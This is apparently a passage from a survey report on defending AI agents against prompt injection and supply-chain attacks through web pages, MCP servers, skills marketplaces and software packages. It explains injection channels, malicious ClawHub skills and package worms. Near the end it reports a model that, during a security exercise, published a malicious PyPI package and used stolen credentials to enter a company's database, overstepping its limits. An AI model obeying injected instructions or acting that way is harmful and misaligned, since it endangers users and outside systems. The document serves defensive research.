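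Consent requests stop working if there are too many. Iqbal's count suggests that users could tolerate being asked only about third-party elements, since 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have led to no requests on pages without an attack. Each plan covered only one page, so longer tasks would lead to more requests.

Nearly all of these requests would be harmless. If one page in a thousand carried an attack like those in Iqbal's test, and the model obeyed such attacks as readily as it did there, about one request in 800 would come from an attacker. The share would be about one in 100,000 at the rate of attacks that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. People who have approved hundreds of harmless requests are likely to approve the next one, especially if it is for a button labeled "Continue". Iqbal counted the requests but didn't test how people respond to them.

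Trail of Bits considers letting users review everything the model is about to read, but warns that they may accept long documents without reading them, which would make the review "security theater". UCM's requests are easier to judge because the user sees the agent's question, the original text and the short proposed answer.

Consent based on authorship also misses some of the most serious actions. About 90% of the steps in INTACT's plans were on the site's own elements, which usually include the checkout button. An operator who uses a rule like INTACT's therefore also needs one like Chrome's, which depends on what the action does. The harness could make fewer requests if it didn't request consent for third-party steps that the user can easily undo, which were about a fifth of the third-party steps in Iqbal's count.

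### Where protection belongs

Researchers disagree about which part of the system should provide most of the protection. The argument for a more resistant model is that it helps on every site, without labels, lists or extra waiting. It may also be the only defense against deception within the task, such as fake reviews, which Villa and colleagues leave to the model's own reasoning. Models are also improving. When Chow and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Baya's operations but none of its protection, the model took no step toward the attacker's aim in any of the 84 attacks.

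However, when the same model used only a browser, it took such a step in a quarter of the attacks on the forum. A model's resistance therefore depends partly on how it views the page. Iqbal points out that OpenAI itself doubts prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

Iqbal proposes putting the protection in the agent's interface to the page, where ordinary code can enforce limits that no text can override. Identifying who wrote each part of the page requires monitoring it as it loads, because scripts keep adding and changing elements. The main objection is that this takes time and loses context. The tracing also runs alongside the page's own scripts, which could tamper with it. To prevent this, Iqbal suggests moving the tracing into the browser, so that the interface and the browser would work together.

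One argument for browser limits is that similar limits have worked before. Trail of Bits argues that hostile text misuses an agent much as older attacks misused a logged-in browser, and that the same-origin policy brought those attacks under control. The browser can enforce such limits without any site's help, and Parker expects that it will be possible to audit them there too. Villa and colleagues reply that limiting agents by domain is too coarse, because a trusted shop's site contains strangers' reviews, and a misled agent can leak data through the site's own messages or comments. They are right that origin limits aren't enough, but those limits still stop a malicious review from sending the agent to the user's bank site.

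Nikolić and colleagues would like sites to mark the regions where strangers can write, as some sites already publish a Content Security Policy (CSP). The site owner knows which parts of the page show users' text, and every visiting agent could use the labels. OpenAI already asks site owners to add descriptive tags that help its Atlas browser. Iqbal replies that sites adopt security measures slowly, as they did with CSP, and that owners can't label text if they don't know a supplier's script will add it. That reply is strongest for advertising and weakest for reviews and comments, because the owner chose where those appear.

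Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that the designs deal with different writers.

| Design | A hostile review in the site's own document | Text that a third party's script wrote there | Text in an unrelated frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' origin rule | Can affect only that site | Can affect only that site | Adds an origin if the agent reads it, which blocks further requests |
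| Chrome's full design | Reaches the model | Reaches the model | Hidden |
| INTACT | Can affect only the decision about the review | The same, and the user must consent to any action on it | The same as script-written text |
| UCM | Hidden if labeled | Hidden if labeled | Hidden if labeled |
| Prismata | Removed or read-only if recognized | Removed or read-only if recognized | Removed or read-only if recognized |
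| Baya | Can change values but not add steps | Can change values but not add steps | Can change values but not add steps |

In the two cases where text reaches Chrome's model, the critic and the confirmations are still in place.

Labeling untrusted regions or building a fixed set of operations is practical for an agent that works on a few approved sites, but not for one that browses the open web. INTACT and Prismata need no preparation for each site, but they are still research prototypes. The operator of an open-web agent can already keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need, restrict which sites it may act on during a task, and require approval for payments and messages. These measures don't depend on knowing who wrote the hostile text, so they still apply when the inventory of writers is incomplete.

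## Following the chain through tools, skills and software packages

Many agents take in text from the outside services they query, the instruction files their users have downloaded, and the software they install to finish a task. Limits on which sites an agent may visit don't cover these channels, so the inventory has to list the people who can write to them.

### How tools, skills and packages reach an agent

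The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP server offers tools such as a product search or a calendar, each with a name and a description. The harness shows the model these descriptions, the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, and the harness passes the server's response back. The server's operator therefore writes text that the model reads before and during a task. Some servers run on the user's computer as a downloaded package, and others run on the operator's machines. A server may also pass on other people's text, such as sellers' descriptions and customers' reviews.

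A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. Its content can come from its publisher, anyone who gains control of where it is stored, or the owner of any page or file it makes the agent fetch. For *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. They found that 17.7% of its skills fetched content from third parties and 2.9% loaded instructions or code from an outside address while running. One skill, for a social network called Moltbook, had agents check the site for new instructions every few hours. Moltbook's operator could have used this skill to instruct the agents of 1.5 million users.

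Coding agents also use software packages from npm or PyPI, Python's main registry. An agent may install a package without asking, and that package usually brings in others it depends on. The maintainers of any of these packages can change what runs on the machine.

*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional software, whose developers choose and check the components before release. An agent may choose its documents, tools and packages while it works, so a reviewer can't list them all in advance and needs a log of what the agent loaded.

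### Vetting, versions and authority

| Supplier | Who vets it | Can a user keep one version? | How the agent treats its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page script | The site's operator, at level 1 | No, only the site's operator can, with subresource integrity (SRI) | As page content, which should have no authority |
| MCP server | Hardly anyone in the official registry | Yes if it is a downloaded package, no if it is remote | Descriptions guide the choice of tool, and results should have no authority |
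| Skill | Depends on the marketplace | Yes, except for anything it fetches | As instructions to follow |
| Package | The registry in part, and the developer | Yes, by version number and hash | Documentation should have no authority, but the code runs with the agent's permissions |

Marketplaces differ in how they vet skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub hosts and reviews uploads itself, while Skills.sh lists skills kept in other people's code repositories. Skills Directory does too, but it moderates submissions. All three show scan results, which flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on Skills Directory.

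Most of these alarms are probably false. Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged skills with the projects they came from, checking, for example, whether a skill that handles passwords belonged to a password manager. Of 2,887 skill-repository pairs, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check needs a GitHub repository, and the study lists none for ClawHub's uploads, so the 0.52% is a poor guide to ClawHub.

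The scanners also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills among 150,108 in seven registries, and 262 of the 400 were in the three marketplaces that already scan skills. In tests for *MalSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 35.6% of malicious skills with fixed rules. With a language model, it caught 92.7% but also flagged more than a third of the harmless skills. At those rates, in a marketplace where one skill in 375 was malicious, as in the *MalSkills* survey, only about one alarm in 150 would be correct. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) documents how often ClawHub's verdict and three independent scanners disagree about the same skill.

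The larger problem with MCP servers is that they can change after being approved. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Among the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these had only rewritten the description, which is often harmless, but 370 of the 8,900 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover.

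The registry doesn't record the tool descriptions that the model reads, so these figures don't show how often those descriptions change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) gives some idea, reporting that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1% by the latest versions of the servers it tracked. According to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), how often a user should re-scan a live server's tools has not been measured.

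Kraishan recommends that the user's software record each server's host and the hash of each downloaded package, and alert the user if either changes. An operator can also save the tool descriptions at approval and compare them with the current ones at the start of each session. For a remote server, this comparison detects changes to the descriptions but not to the code behind them.

Keeping a complete copy of a skill works better than only linking to its repository, because a link can end up sending users to a new owner. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that someone else could have taken over, affecting 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. The sale of polyfill.io created a similar risk.

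Skills differ from web pages most in their authority. A user installs a skill so that the agent will follow it, whereas an agent that obeys a sentence in a product review has made a mistake. Training a model to distrust instructions in outside content therefore offers little protection against a malicious skill. Unit 42 adds that skills are not isolated from the agent's own permissions, so a malicious skill, once installed, has complete control over the agent's identity.

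Tool descriptions have less authority than skills, but an attacker can still hide instructions in them. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious case of this in 14,353 servers, though it could recover tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,400 repositories, and the scanner would miss disguised wording.

### Advertisements in tool results

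An MCP server can also earn money from its answers. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how many do. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 remote server addresses, and 101,363 responded without requiring a login. They then sent test queries to read-only tools and got usable answers from 79,892 servers. They also read the code of 122,656 downloadable packages.

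Advertising was rare. The researchers found evidence of it on 579 of the open servers (0.57%) and in 52 of the packages (0.04%). The evidence was in the server's description of itself on 495 servers and in its answers on 226; 142 servers had both. The 226 is a minimum, because the researchers estimate from a weighted sample that about 496 servers return ads. They couldn't examine the 159,724 addresses that require credentials.

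The researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents, but few of the ads they found came through these networks. Server operators had placed the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers (the paper gives both 116 and 117), and on most of the rest the researchers couldn't tell who had placed them. In the packages, almost all the ads were the operator's own. On the web, by contrast, an exchange often chooses the ad.

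"Advertisement" has a broad meaning in this study. Most of the advertisements that operators placed were affiliate links, which pay a commission if the user buys something. A linked product may have deserved its place in the results anyway. Paid placements were much rarer, with 197 on nine servers.

The researchers checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of disclosure, based on American and European rules.

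| Disclosure | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Reason the ad was selected | 5.5% |
| None of the five | 42.2% |

About 65% of the links did not show their destination, mostly because they used a redirect on the operator's own domain. An agent would have to open such a link to learn which shop it was recommending. Ad-blocking lists offer little help, since the most widely used one matched only 4.5% of the links.

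Repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, but adding an intention to buy changed many of them, even when the subject stayed the same. The labeling didn't change with the query. Operators have a reason to leave labels out, because in experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite, agents were less likely to choose an item marked "sponsored".

The study ends at the server's answer, so it doesn't show how often users learn that a recommendation is paid. Even when a server labels an ad, the user sees the label only if the model repeats it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard field in MCP results for the label, the advertiser and the link's destination, which the harness could display regardless of what the model wrote. That would help with operators who are willing to disclose. For the others, the researchers suggest that harnesses and directories check the declarations against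 the commission codes and redirects in the links.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading skills to ClawHub that posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarizers, but led users to password-stealing software. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February, its researchers had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which lowered the malicious share from 12% to about 8%.

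OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes a separate investigation of the same attacks. The investigation began with 28 skills and grew to cover 386. One account had published 354 of them.

Other published totals range from more than 230 to 1,184. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) repeats the lower figure from another source, and the higher one originated in Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed only 76.

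| Source | What the count covers | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | Skills on ClawHub and GitHub, 27 January to 1 February | Over 230 |
| Koi | Skills available on ClawHub at the first audit | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware | Uploads to ClawHub up to 2 February | 386 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills ever on ClawHub by 3 February, if a person confirmed them | 76 |
| Antiy CERT | Packages ever on ClawHub by 5 February, including removed ones | 1,184 |
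| Koi's update | Continued scanning up to 16 February | 824 |

The counts differ partly because they were taken on different dates, and attackers were uploading hundreds of skills within days. Antiy CERT's total is higher than Koi's later one mainly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. It also includes 390 skills from an account that doesn't appear in OpenSourceMalware's list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used the strictest test and didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so their count of 76 is a minimum. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, rates 49 as likely malicious.

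Copies affect the counts even more. One account published 28 versions of a single "auto-updater" under slightly different names, and most investigators counted each name separately. Two accounts were responsible for 90% of Antiy CERT's total. Counting attackers instead would give perhaps a dozen or fewer. For an agent's operator, Koi's first result doesn't mean a 12% chance that any given skill is malicious, because the copies would have been a poor match for most searches.

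According to Antiy CERT, a user needed only a GitHub account at least a week old to publish on ClawHub, and OpenSourceMalware found no sign that anyone scanned the uploads. ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills, began hiding any skill that three users had reported, and later added automated scanning. When Antiy CERT published its report, 60 malicious skills were still available and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts, so these counts are weak evidence of harm.

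Surveys of larger collections found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 skills with hidden malicious functions in a sample drawn from 134,934. These counts are also minimums, because people reviewed only the skills that a program had flagged.

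### Two attacks through packages

In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through npm. It stole credentials from developers who installed an infected package, then used them to infect packages those developers maintained. By some counts it reached more than 1,000 packages. npm removed the infected versions, and developers had to replace any password or key the worm might have copied. The worm could spread between two packages that didn't depend on each other if they had the same maintainer, and a list of dependencies wouldn't show that connection.

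A smaller attack in February 2026 reached users of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm. The altered version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers without asking, though OpenClaw itself isn't malware. It was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. Cline's developers replaced it and revoked the credential.

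An operator can reduce this risk by pinning the version and hash of every package the agent uses, including the agent's own software, and waiting a few days before accepting updates. The wait also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception.

### Agents as writers

Agents can also post comments, edit code and publish packages that people and other agents read. Jiang and colleagues point out that one agent's output can become another's input.

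In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security exercise. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

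Anthropic first described this incident and two others as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it judged the model's behavior misaligned because the model had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued its task recklessly. The company found no attempt to hide the actions and no goal beyond the exercise. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. In a simulated repeat, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for two newer models.

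For the 15 systems, it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the package. An inventory that lists package maintainers already covers this risk, as long as the reviewer doesn't assume that each account belongs to a person. An agent's operator also has to check what the agent can publish, and under whose name, because the agent may be a supplier in someone else's chain.

### Which web findings carry over

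Tools, skills and software packages also form long chains. A skill can fetch instructions from a site, and a package can depend on others that have their own dependencies. The ClawHub scan shows how many skills rely on a source beyond their publisher, but it doesn't measure how far the chains continue. For MCP servers, there is no good count of even this first step, because users can't see a remote server's suppliers, just as they can't see the suppliers behind server-side tagging on websites.

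On the web, a few suppliers reach most sites. Kraishan cites earlier research that found risk in npm was similarly concentrated among a few maintainers. The published evidence on skills is about attackers instead. VirusTotal (2026) traced 314 malicious skills to a single user, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the activity it covers to one actor. Blocking a few accounts can therefore remove most known malicious skills, but these findings don't show which honest publishers' accounts would do the most damage if attackers took them over.

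Parties in the chain are also often disguised. An affiliate link behind the operator's own redirect hides the shop, much as a site's subdomain can hide an analytics company. It is harder to notice when a server moves to another host but keeps its name, because no label on the tool's results would show the change.

The largest gap in the evidence, as on the web, is how often honest suppliers are compromised. Kraishan's census counts weaknesses in code and changes in listings, and the skill surveys mostly count uploads that were malicious from the start. There is also no survey of how many servers and skills an ordinary agent has installed, comparable to the surveys of typical web pages. An operator can count these for one agent fairly easily, unless the agent can install more by itself.
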